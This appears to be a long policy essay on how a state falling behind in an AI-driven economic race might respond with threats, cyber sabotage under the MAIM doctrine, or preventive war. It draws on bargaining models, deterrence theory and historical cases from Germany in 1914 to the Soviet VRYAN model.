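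In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest game, both countries grow fastest if they cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other whether or not the other cooperates, so both do so. Adding sudden "wonder weapons" or the option of striking first makes the situation less stable, while adding risks to both countries, such as AI that escapes human control, can make cooperation possible again.

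These arguments are about a military breakthrough, and they don't apply easily to a leader that gets richer and sells software. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this. If AI spreads through economies gradually, as earlier industrial technologies did, they expect other states to keep up well enough to maintain rough military parity. They also argue that a decisive advantage requires an extremely rapid leap in capability, because rivals could match or disrupt anything slower. The fifteen-year scenario is a problem for their view only if Davidson and Sytsma are right that an economic lead could grow too fast for others to catch up by copying.

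### Slow and uncertain shifts

Readers of Delaney's essay raised further doubts. One reader put the chance that a sole developer of superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage at under 10 percent, mainly because nuclear retaliation is hard to prevent, and expected governments to be just as sceptical. Another thought that superintelligence would look like a harmless commercial product for a long time, while its military uses emerged slowly and mostly out of sight.

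Using the illustrative numbers, suppose the rival isn't sure that it will decline. It thinks its chance of winning will either stay at 0.5 or drop so far that the leader will have no need to concede anything. Waiting is then worth 1 + 3.6 × (1 − q), where q is the probability of the drop, and the rival attacks if q is above one in six. Delaney's estimate of q would be high enough for war and the reader's would not, so their disagreement affects whether the rival attacks, at least when the losses from war are as low as c = 0.1. With c = 0.45, the rival would not attack even if it were certain of the drop.

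The speed of the decline matters even more. If the rival's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in one year, waiting is worth 1.9 and attacking is worth 4, so it attacks. If the chance falls by three percentage points a year for ten years, the rival never attacks, provided the leader gives it 67 percent of what is in dispute in the first year and 40 percent in the tenth. After that, the rival accepts 10 percent for ever. The rival ends up equally weak in both cases, but when the decline is slow, fighting is never better for it than accepting that year's offer. If the leader offered only an even split in the first year, the rival would attack.

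This suggests that a gradual rise to dominance could well be peaceful, even if the rival was unhappy with it. Fearon is also cautious about treating fear of decline as a sufficient cause of war. He thinks it combined with other causes to make Germany more willing to risk war in 1914.

But AI-driven growth might not stay gradual. In Davidson's equation, the gap between two economies widens slowly for about two decades and then very fast. If the gap in military power widened the same way, a rival could be right to accept the leader's offers for years and then decline so much in a single year that no offer could make up for it.

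## Whether threats of force can stop gradual, non-violent gains

A state that is falling behind could threaten war instead of accepting the leader's terms or starting a war. The UN Charter forbids threats of force as well as force itself, but a threat that worked would avoid a war. To work, it would have to be believed, and few governments would believe that a rival meant to start a nuclear war over one quarter's economic growth.

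### What makes a threat believable

Deterrence means persuading another government not to do something by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Suppose the leader would gain G from some step, retaliation would cost it D, and it thinks the rival will retaliate with probability q. The leader holds back if

q × D > G

Nuclear weapons make D so large that even a tiny q can deter. If the leader would lose ten thousand times as much in a nuclear war as it stood to gain, any chance of retaliation above one in ten thousand would deter it. Karl Mueller makes the same point without the formula in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

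The rival can't simply choose q, because retaliation would hurt the rival too. Once the leader has taken the step, the rival may have little to gain by carrying out its threat, and the leader knows this. *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling's standard work on the subject, describes ways to make such threats more believable. A government can station its own soldiers where an attacker would have to kill them, as the United States did in West Berlin. It can also publicly stake its reputation on carrying out the threat, or start a dangerous process that neither side fully controls. But leaders dislike committing themselves in advance, and Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to follow through on threats over the past decade.

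Other threats need no such devices, because the state would want to carry them out anyway. A country will usually fight if it is invaded, so its neighbours believe it when it says it will.

Schelling also distinguished deterrence from compellence, his word for using threats to make someone act or stop acting. Compellence is usually harder, since the target has to give way in public and can always ask for more time. A rival that wants the leader to stop growing, or to give up customers it already has, is attempting compellence. The leader also has no reason to slow down if it thinks the rival will attack its data centres whatever it does.

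### The problem of small steps

Schelling used the example of a child at the water's edge to explain what he called salami tactics. A parent tells the child not to go in. The child sits on the bank with both feet in the water, then stands up, then wades about, and soon the parent is shouting at it not to swim out of sight. Each thing the child did was not much worse than what it had been doing a moment earlier.

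A country that leads in AI could extend its lead over a rival in the same way, even without planning to. In March, one of its companies might win a contract to run a bank's fraud checks. In April, its chatbots might gain another few million users in the rival's cities, and in May the country's share of world output might rise by a fifth of a percentage point. The rival's government would look absurd if it threatened war over any one of these gains.

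Some invented numbers show when the rival would fight. Let everything in dispute be worth 100 to the rival, let the leader take 1 a month, and let a war that ended the losses cost the rival 30. A rival that thought only about the coming month would never fight, because it would always be comparing a loss of 1 with a loss of 30. Suppose instead that it looks ahead and thinks there is a chance s each month that the leader's gains will stop for good, perhaps because other countries have copied its technology. If we ignore the fact that the leader eventually runs out of things to take, the rival's expected loss from waiting is

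1 + (1 − s) + (1 − s)² + … = 1/s

A rival prefers war if 1/s is more than 30, that is, if s is below about 3.3 percent. If it puts s at 5 percent, it expects to lose only 20 more, so it waits. A year later it has lost 12, and if it still puts s at 5 percent, it waits again. It may grow more pessimistic as the months pass, but it also has less left to fight for. After 70 months it has only 30 left to lose, so war is no longer worth it, whatever its estimate of s.

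If the leader tried to take 40 at once, letting it happen would be worse for the rival than a war, so the leader would have good reason to believe a threat to fight. In the earlier model of preventive war, the rival knew how far it was going to fall. Small steps are effective because they hide how far the rival will fall.

Schelling's work suggests two remedies. The rival can look for a line so distinct that crossing it can't pass for one more small step, or it can match small steps with small punishments.

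### Where a rival could draw a line

Schelling thought the limits that hold in war are simple. Enemies in the Second World War could recognise "no gas" as a rule without negotiating it, whereas "only a little gas" would have led to arguments about how much, where and against whom. A rival in an AI race would need an equally clear limit.

| Possible line | Could both sides see the leader cross it? | Main weakness |
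|---|---|---|
| The leader produces more than half of world output | Roughly, some months later | Nothing in particular happens at half |
| The leader builds a data centre above a set size | Usually, from satellite images | It can build several smaller ones, or get more from the same chips |
| AI does most of the leader's AI research | Hardly, because it happens inside companies | The change is gradual |
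| The leader runs a covert influence campaign | Often only afterwards, and the leader can deny it | States already do this to each other |
| The leader cuts off computing that hospitals or banks need | Yes, within hours | The rival is already dependent by then |
| The leader uses armed force | Yes | The pact already forbids it |

When a rival's AI gains are gradual, they cross no clear line for using force until late. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable. It recommends that American officials rehearse when and how they might act to keep China from reaching AGI, which suggests the American government hasn't decided where its own line would be.

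Announcing a line also has a drawback. Mueller points out that an opponent can safely come right up to a precise line, whereas a vaguer threat might have kept the opponent further away.

The cut-off is probably the most promising line in the table because it happens on a particular day, both governments know about it, and it harms the rival enough to make a strong response believable. A rival could say in advance that it will tolerate the leader's growth but will treat any use of the rival's dependence to extract concessions as a grave hostile act. That threat would at least concern something the leader can refrain from doing, but it would not stop the dependence from growing, and the rival might have few good responses left by the time it needed one.

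### Nuclear weapons after AGI

How badly the rival needs such a line depends on what the leader could eventually do to it. Fearon, who developed the bargaining theory of preventive war, thinks the leader could do less than most writers on AI assume. In his chapter of the same RAND collection, he argues that AGI is unlikely to make it much easier to take large amounts of territory from a state with nuclear weapons.

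Following Schelling, Fearon thinks nuclear weapons changed politics because a state can use them to destroy another's cities without first defeating its army. His main example is North Korea, which has less than half the population of South Korea, 7 percent of the United States' and 2 percent of China's, and a tiny economy compared with any of theirs. Before 1945, a country like that would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. North Korea can now deter an invasion by itself. The United States has thousands more warheads and vastly more money, but this hasn't noticeably helped it to stop Kim Jong Un's weapons programme. If AGI made the leader hundreds of times richer than its rival, the leader would be in much the same position as the United States is with North Korea.

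The leader could escape this threat only by destroying the rival's weapons before launch or by stopping nearly all of them in flight. Disarming the rival would mean dealing with submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles almost simultaneously. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse, and Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance of success. The rival could also keep making the problem harder by adding decoys, isolating its command systems from outside networks, or moving its missile submarines to inland lakes such as Baikal or Qinghai. Fearon thinks a near-perfect missile defence would be harder still, because an attacker can use missiles that change course unpredictably or deliver its weapons another way.

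Fearon concedes that AGI might weaken an arsenal as currently deployed. The arsenal's owner would respond, and some responses would themselves be dangerous, such as deploying missiles that nobody can recall or redirect after launch.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less reassured. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence, since it is supposed to be something we can't yet conceive of, and he prefers to ask what it could not do. They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. Fearon would answer that if we assume AI could do anything physics permits, the only policy that makes sense is to destroy all such research at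 once.

Neither side can prove its case, but Fearon's is stronger for gradual gains, because a rival that falls behind over fifteen years can use that time to improve its submarines and decoys. His argument is weakest when a secret project makes a sudden leap.

### What an arsenal does not protect

If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed rival has less to fear from falling behind. However rich the leader becomes, it can't invade the rival or overthrow its government by force. The rival can also resist coercion on matters it considers vital by raising the risk of nuclear war. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a crisis between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A government defending its survival will probably accept more risk than one seeking better terms of trade. Non-military dominance over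 a nuclear state might therefore never be complete, because the state could still refuse to give in on the issues it cared about most.

The auction also makes the rival's threats to use force over slow losses hard to believe. The rival has more at stake than the leader when the leader demands that it change its system of government, but less when it demands that the leader shut down its best laboratories. A rival that threatened to risk its cities to win back 1 percent of a market would be bidding far more than the market was worth to it.

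North Korea is another example. Its nuclear weapons protect Kim's rule, but they haven't made other countries trade with it or lift their sanctions, and its people remain poor. The country has had to accept exclusion from most of the world economy, while the United States can tolerate a nuclear North Korea that it can't invade.

An arsenal helps even less against influence operations, because if voters choose a government that favours the AI leader, that government will control the missiles. Fearon says nobody could do much if AGI could quickly persuade huge majorities of whatever its controller wanted. He considers this fanciful and expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead.

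A nuclear arsenal and a no-attack pact both help protect the rival against invasion and bombardment, but neither does much to stop the AI leader from gaining power through growth, persuasion or the rival's dependence on it.

### When leaders believe otherwise

The rival's government may not share Fearon's view. Mueller argues that whether a state attacks depends more on what its leaders believe and expect about AI than on how fast the technology is actually advancing. A government could start a war to prevent a disarming strike that was never possible. Companies in the leading state make this more likely if they tell investors that AGI will transform the balance of power. Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell the technology, but doubts that the American government could do much to quieten the companies that profit from overselling it.

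Beliefs had this effect in RAND exercises where participants advised the US government on how to respond to AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' recommendations also depended on how much time they thought was left. Because participants don't face the consequences of their advice, the exercises are better evidence of how such people reason than of what a president would do.

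Mistaken beliefs can also keep the peace. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might not mind American companies reaching AGI first if they expected to copy it quickly and use it better.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "engaging in ostensibly harmless activity". But they acknowledge that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

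In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. The Soviet Union hadn't attacked anyone, Cuba had agreed to host the missiles, and the United States kept similar ones in Turkey. President Kennedy nevertheless imposed a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove them. He later told an aide that he had put the chance of war between one in three and even. The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles, and in return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove the American missiles from Turkey.

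The Cuban missile crisis shows that a government may run a terrible risk over a change in the balance of power that involved no violence. But it differs from a slow economic defeat in ways that made Kennedy's threat easier to believe. Kennedy had warned in September that the United States would not accept offensive missiles in Cuba, and photographs later proved that the Soviet Union had put them there. The remedy was also simple, since ships could carry the missiles away, whereas a country that is ahead economically has no similarly simple way to reverse its growth.

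Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see that the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself. That would be the closest equivalent to the missile sites, much closer than a rising share of world output.

Kennedy's first move, a naval blockade, would also have broken most no-attack pacts, because blockades count as aggression under both the 1933 and the 1974 definitions.

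### MAIM and its ladder

Schelling's second remedy was to split a large threat into small ones, so that a state can prove it is serious by punishing the first few offences. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes something similar for AI, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues base their argument on a state racing to build superintelligence alone. If the state keeps control of the system, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the system may endanger everyone. Either outcome threatens the survival of other great powers, so they will disable the project before it is finished. They have a good chance of succeeding because the largest data centres are hard to hide or defend, and building one underground could take three to five times as long. A government that understands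 this won't try to race ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position, whether or not they recognise it.

The responses escalate in steps. A state would begin with espionage to learn what its rival was building. It could then try covert sabotage that makes the project go wrong without an obvious cause, followed by open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. The next step would be physical strikes on the same targets, and the last would be wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

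MAIM covers only some non-military gains. It targets projects that might give one state a monopoly of power, and Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections so that governments can spare data centres that only run consumer services. A leader that grew rich by selling such services would mostly not be a target. It might become one if its growth depended on self-improving AI, as growth did in nearly all of Sytsma's runaway simulations, because its research would then look just like a bid for superintelligence.

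Even where MAIM applies, it may not work. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. Delaney gives about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, there is about a 60 percent chance that it will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it attacks, there is about a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these estimates gives MAIM roughly a 25 percent chance of working. The estimates are one analyst's guesses, but they illustrate that a strategy can probably fail even when each step is fairly plausible.

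### Objections and replies

Critics of MAIM repeatedly object that it lacks a clear red line. Michael Mazarr of RAND expects superintelligence to emerge from many small advances, spread unevenly across fields. He concludes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that there is no obvious point at which to attack, and that intelligence about a rival's progress will rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. Delaney adds that the leader in AI could exploit the lack of a clear line by expanding its computing capacity a little at a time.

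Delaney also sets out replies to these objections, drawing partly on Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's response to critics. A threat can deter without a precise trigger. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever shoot. States can also show where the line is during a crisis by moving up the escalation ladder in steps. If a state responds to a new data centre with a minor cyberattack, the leader learns something about where the line is while both sides still have time to negotiate.

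These replies are reasonable for a crisis over one large project. They work less well when the leader gains through a hundred contracts and a slowly rising share of world output, because it wouldn't know which activities had provoked an attack or what to stop doing.

Critics also doubt that sabotage would achieve much. Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Delaney notes that the leading country might spread its training across many sites, but replies that AI computing is still concentrated and would take time to move or harden. Delaney also suggests that the leading country might stop trusting its own models if it suspected tampering.

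Secrecy creates another problem. Hendrycks and colleagues say deterrence holds only if each side knows that the other is ready to sabotage it. But cyber weapons often lose their value once their owner reveals them, because the target can repair the weakness, according to an article in War on the Rocks. A state that demonstrates a cyber weapon to make its threat more believable, as it could by testing a missile, may therefore make the weapon useless.

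Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM could cause the war it is meant to prevent. During the Cold War, each superpower deterred the other because it could retaliate after being hit, so neither needed to act first. Under MAIM, each side has to act before the other achieves AI dominance. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's laboratories and is likely to misread what it sees. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes the related danger that each side will launch an unfinished and unsafe system to stop the other from deploying first.

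Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as temporary and accept that it needs careful maintenance. They want governments to agree on what each rung of the escalation ladder means, build large data centres far from cities, use cyberattacks before missiles, and let inspectors check what the largest facilities are being used for. These measures would reduce the danger, but governments that trusted each other enough to adopt them all might not need to threaten sabotage.

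Other writers would protect AI infrastructure rather than leave it exposed to attack. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a 2022 argument by Baum and co-authors that credible threats to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. Mazarr would disperse and protect the infrastructure, and wants the United States and China to formally promise not to pre-empt each other's progress. Both ideas would make the leader safer but give a frightened rival fewer ways to slow the leader down.

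### Would sabotage break the pact?

Whether a rival would break a bare no-attack pact depends on how far it escalates. Spying on a laboratory would not break the pact. A covert operation that spoiled a training run would probably not break it either, since it involves no armed force, though it would violate the leading country's laws and perhaps other international rules. A cyberattack that blacked out a region or did severe economic damage might count as an armed attack under the positions France and some other governments have taken. A missile strike on a data centre would plainly break the pact, even if it killed nobody.

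A rival that wanted to keep its word could therefore use only the lower part of the ladder, where attacks are least likely to stop the leader. It would also need the leader to read the pact the same way. A government that had lost six months of work and billions of dollars to sabotage might well say that the rival had attacked it, and the pact's wording would not settle whether it was right.

Negotiators could specify in the pact whether sabotage is allowed, but either choice has a drawback. If the pact forbids sabotage, the leader can grow safely, and a desperate rival has no option between complaint and war. If it permits sabotage, the two countries will spend years damaging each other's most valuable industry while officially at peace. A ban seems better if the rival gets something in return, such as a share of the gains or access to the technology. Otherwise, the rival might sign the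 ban and secretly break it.

The leader could try to enforce a ban on attacks with threats of its own, but these might not deter the rival. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might be glad to trade damage to its own AI industry for damage to a better one. To deter such a state, the leader would have to threaten more than equal retaliation, which makes escalation more likely. It would also have to be able to identify its attacker, because a rival that expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear punishment.

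### Do cyber operations lead to war?

The evidence so far suggests that victims of cyberattacks seldom respond with military force. In *What do we know about cyber escalation*, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) concluded from simulations and surveys that cyber operations don't push decision-makers towards force in a crisis. When people had a wide range of responses available, they more often used cyber operations to calm the crisis, and the researchers describe such operations as an "offramp" from escalation.

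Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider reached a compatible result in *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019). In a survey experiment, they asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that had similar effects but used different means. People were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against a conventional or nuclear one. If governments feel the same way, a rival could do damage by hacking that would be too risky to do with a missile. But governments may not react as the public does, because they have secret intelligence, military advisers and alliances to consider.

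*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) studied a more dangerous kind of cyber operation, the hacking of nuclear command systems, in a wargame where 580 players handled a crisis between nuclear-armed states. Some teams could hack the enemy's system, and some learned that their own was vulnerable. Fear of being hacked did not make players rush to use nuclear weapons. The greater danger came from teams that could hack the enemy's system, because confidence made them more willing to attack its nuclear forces. Vulnerability also tempted some players to automate launch decisions or hand them to commanders in advance, which would make an accidental launch more likely.

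This suggests that a rival considering sabotage should worry about its own judgment as well as the leader's reaction. A government that believes its hackers can disable the leader's systems may escalate further than it otherwise would dare, and then find that the attack doesn't work as planned.

These findings are weaker guides to a MAIM campaign than they first appear. Players and survey respondents don't have to live with their decisions. Sulmeyer (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that real cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting effects, because attackers struggled to predict the results and to find enough experts. AI agents could remove some of these limits. States may have stayed calm about cyberattacks mainly because the attacks did so little. A campaign to hold back a rival's AI industry for years would have to do far more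 harm than almost any cyber operation so far, and keep doing it.

The leader might also misunderstand a rival's sabotage. Acton (2020) warns in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that a nuclear state could mistake cyber espionage for the start of an attack on its deterrent. Acton was writing about spying during a conventional war, but the danger could arise in peacetime if the leader ran military systems and commercial AI on the same computers. A rival that meant only to delay a training run might then convince the leader that a nuclear attack was coming.

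## What states have done when a rival pulled ahead

No country has yet come to produce most of the world's output through AI, so evidence about how rivals might react has to come from earlier shifts in power. Close studies of individual shifts are more informative than counts of them, mostly because wars between great powers are rare and leaders' expectations are hard to measure.

### Counting power shifts

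The best-known count of such cases is in the political scientist Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017), which lists sixteen from the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. War followed in twelve. The four peaceful cases are Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and Britain and France facing a reunified Germany since the 1990s.

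Twelve wars in sixteen cases is a rate of 75 percent, but with so few cases, luck could easily produce that result if the true rate were anywhere between about 50 and 90 percent. Allison also didn't choose the cases at random, and there is no agreed rule for when a case begins or ends. The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that Britain let Prussia create a powerful German empire in 1871 and didn't fight it until 1914, which could count as one case or two. Some of the pairings are also doubtful. Allison matches Germany with Britain in 1914, but Germany's generals were at least as worried about Russia. He counts Japan as a rising power that threatened the United States in 1941, when Japan's economy was about a fifth the size of the American economy.

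Dale Copeland tested his trade expectations theory on forty periods of great-power crisis and war since the 1790s. For each one, he used documents and histories to judge whether commerce had mattered and what leaders expected to happen to it. He concluded that expectations of future trade usually explained a turn to confrontation better than the amount of trade at the time did. This method reveals more about what governments were thinking than any data set can, but it relied on Copeland to judge how well his own theory fitted.

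Statistical tests cover far more pairs of states. Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, measured how often the preventive motive was present and estimated its effect on the chance of war. The motive was common but had no consistent effect. That isn't very surprising, since some state is nearly always gaining on another, and these shifts usually don't lead to an attack.

The result might also reflect what researchers can measure. A preventive attacker acts on the power it expects its rival to have, which may differ a lot from the power the rival has now. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) therefore used a statistical model's forecasts of future power as a stand-in for leaders' expectations. They found that when one state is expected to become more likely to win a war against another, the other is more likely to start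 one. This supports the bargaining theory if leaders' forecasts resembled the model's. But leaders had no such model, and some were badly wrong about which states were gaining power.

Schub argues in *Unfair fights* that preventive conflict is more likely when two states start out very unequal, and that pairs approaching equality, the case Allison emphasises, are not especially dangerous. If so, it is mildly reassuring that the two states in the fifteen-year scenario start out equal. The typical preventive attacker in Schub's argument is also a strong state that strikes a weak one before it can arm, whereas the AI leader's rival would soon be the weaker side.

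### Buying off the declining state

In the bargaining model of preventive war discussed earlier, the rising state could offer its rival at most everything in dispute that year. In *War with Sovereign Debt*, Krainin, Ramsay and Wang point out that a rising state could borrow against its future gains and offer much more.

In their example, the stakes are worth 1 a year, each year counts for 0.95 of the one before, war costs half a year's stakes, and the rising state will eventually have an even chance of winning. What it could secure by fighting later is then worth

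0.5 × 0.95/0.05 − 0.5 = 9

or nine years' worth of everything in dispute. If bankers will lend against that sum, the rising state can make a far more generous offer now, and many wars become avoidable.

But bankers lend only if they expect to get their money back, and a state that fails to rise may be unable to repay. A small chance of an enormous gain in power is therefore more dangerous than a good chance of a moderate one, even if the average gain is the same. Krainin and colleagues give the example of a nuclear weapons programme, and lenders might see a bid for superintelligence in the same way. Higher interest rates also make war more likely in their model. *Preventive War and Sovereign Debt* (2022), the published version of the work, supports the prediction about interest rates by extending Lemke's study of major-power pairs from 1816 to 1992. Very fast AI growth would probably push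 interest rates up, so the leader might find it harder to borrow when it most needed to.

The model assumes that a rising state repays its debts whenever it can, which Krainin and colleagues call a stark simplification. That assumption is generous for a state on its way to dominating the world economy, because if the state couldn't credibly promise restraint to its rival, it might also struggle to convince foreign lenders that it would repay them.

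### Germany and Russia, 1914

The political scientist Jack Levy sums up the logic of preventive war as "better now than later". Germany's military leaders reasoned this way about Russia.

Russia lost a war with Japan in 1905 and then went through a revolution, but it recovered quickly. It had about 170 million people to Germany's 67 million. In 1914 its government approved a plan to enlarge the army by about 40 percent by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would carry troops to the western border. Once the railways were finished, Russia would need about eighteen days to mobilise instead of thirty.

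Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, while Russia was still assembling its forces, and then turn east. The plan depended on Russia mobilizing slowly, and by 1917 it would probably no longer work. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came, the better. The foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled Moltke urging him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a war while Germany could still win it.

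After a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne in June 1914, Germany promised Austria-Hungary unconditional support against Serbia, knowing that Russia might intervene. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, took care to make Russia look like the aggressor so that German socialists would back the war. He later admitted that it had been, in a sense, a preventive war.

Levy accepts that German leaders wanted war to block Russia's rise, but he knows of no case in which the preventive motive alone was enough to cause a war. In 1914 Germany also feared losing Austria-Hungary, its only dependable ally, and it might have kept waiting had there been no assassination. Historians still disagree about how much Berlin was to blame.

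Germany still had access to trade. It was one of the world's largest exporters and Russia's biggest trading partner, and its industry was far more advanced than Russia's. A state can therefore start a war because a neighbour is outgrowing it, even while trade continues. But Russia's growth was directly producing more soldiers and railways near the German border. A state whose AI lead improved only hospitals and factories would give its rival less reason for alarm, if the rival believed that the same systems weren't also designing weapons.

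### Japan and the United States, 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. Washington restricted exports of aviation fuel in 1940, and then of scrap metal. In late July 1941, as Japan occupied southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. Britain and the Dutch authorities took similar steps, and Japan lost nearly all its imported oil.

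Roosevelt may not have intended a complete embargo. The order allowed officials to license some sales, but they refused to release the money to pay for them, and by the time Roosevelt returned to the matter the policy had become hard to reverse. A government worried about being cut off therefore has reason to watch what another country's agencies do as well as what its president promises.

At the end of July 1941, the head of the Japanese naval staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that the navy had enough oil for two years, or for eighteen months if it had to fight. The United States was also building ships much faster than Japan could. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 percent of the American fleet's strength at the end of 1941 to about 30 percent by 1944. In September the leadership gave its diplomats until October to negotiate a settlement. It later extended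 the deadline, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

Few Japanese leaders expected to defeat the United States outright. They planned to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, fortify the islands around their conquests, and hope that the Americans would settle rather than fight their way across the Pacific. The plan was unlikely to work, but waiting looked worse to them. Japan and the United States had both renounced war in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, but the pact had no visible effect.

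The American oil embargo on Japan fits Copeland's theory well, but it is an imperfect precedent for AI. The United States cut off the oil because Japan was invading its neighbours, and Japan could have regained it by giving up some of its conquests. A peaceful rival cut off by an AI leader that just wanted to stay ahead would have no such concession to make, so its position might be worse than Japan's. Growing American naval power was also putting pressure on Japan, so we can't tell whether the embargo alone would have led it to war.

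### Britain and the United States around 1900

The American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s. By 1913 the United States made about 32 percent of the world's manufactured goods and Britain about 14 percent. In 1902 the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, wrote that Britain could have reduced American power to a manageable level by intervening in the American Civil War, and that such a chance would not come again.

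Britain gave way to the United States one issue at a time. In 1895 President Grover Cleveland demanded that Britain submit a border dispute with Venezuela to arbitration, and hinted at war. Britain agreed after some hesitation. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to share control of any canal across Central America, and in 1903 a British judge sided with the Americans over Alaska's border with Canada. The Royal Navy brought most of its Caribbean ships home.

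Kim and Morrow (1992) expect predictable shifts in power to go roughly this way. A rising state presses its demands as it gains strength and its rival grants them, so grievances don't build to the point where only a major war could settle them.

Britain had several reasons to give way. Germany was building a large navy a few hundred miles from the English coast, and around 1900 Russia and France also looked more dangerous than the United States. The American army was small and an ocean away from Britain, but British Canada would have been very hard to defend. Britain also depended on American grain and cotton, which American sellers had no plans to cut off. Many people in both countries considered the two nations related, and British politicians found it easier to trust an English-speaking democracy than the Kaiser.

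In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), Schweller offers a more general explanation, arguing that declining authoritarian leaders have preferred preventive war, while no democracy has ever started one. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, which many scholars call preventive, makes the claim about democracies hard to keep as an absolute rule, although Iraq was not close to overtaking the United States. If the tendency is real, the risk of preventive war over AI depends a good deal on whether the state falling behind is a democracy. Krainin and colleagues suggest in passing that access to credit may also have helped keep the peace, but the United States did not buy Britain's consent with borrowed money.

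The longer-term result was close to non-military dominance, at least on some questions. In 1956 Britain and France invaded Egypt, with Israel, after it nationalised the Suez Canal. The American government opposed the invasion. Until Britain agreed to withdraw, Washington refused to support the pound, which was losing value quickly, or to let Britain draw on the International Monetary Fund. Britain withdrew, although it had tested a nuclear weapon four years earlier, and nobody in London seriously thought of threatening the United States. A nuclear-armed state yielded to financial pressure on a matter its prime minister considered vital, but it yielded to an ally and was still free to run its own affairs at home.

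### The Soviet Union in the 1980s

The Soviet Union is the closest match to a nuclear-armed rival losing an AI race. It fell behind the United States while it had thousands of nuclear missiles, and the two countries had no shared language or values to make the loss easier to accept. Because the rivalry ended peacefully, it can be easy to overlook how frightened some Soviet officials became.

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began using a computer model called VRYAN, a Russian abbreviation for "surprise nuclear missile attack". According to *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a once-secret American review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1990), about 200 employees fed the model data on 40,000 weighted items. These were chosen from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. The state planning committee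 supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

The KGB's experts fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it:

| Soviet score | What the KGB's experts took it to mean |
|---|---|
| 70 | A comfortable margin |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The score by 1984 |
| Below 40 | Dangerously inferior, so that the KGB could no longer guarantee the country's security |

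Some KGB officials had expected new technology to raise the score, but it fell. The Politburo, the small group that ran the Soviet Union, reportedly received the results every month.

The scale rested on the KGB analysts' belief that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive overall superiority. They therefore read Soviet economic decline as evidence of approaching danger, even though a smaller budget or workforce doesn't itself make an American attack more likely. The two governments had agreed in 1973 not to threaten or use force against each other, but this evidently did little to reassure the people who ran VRYAN.

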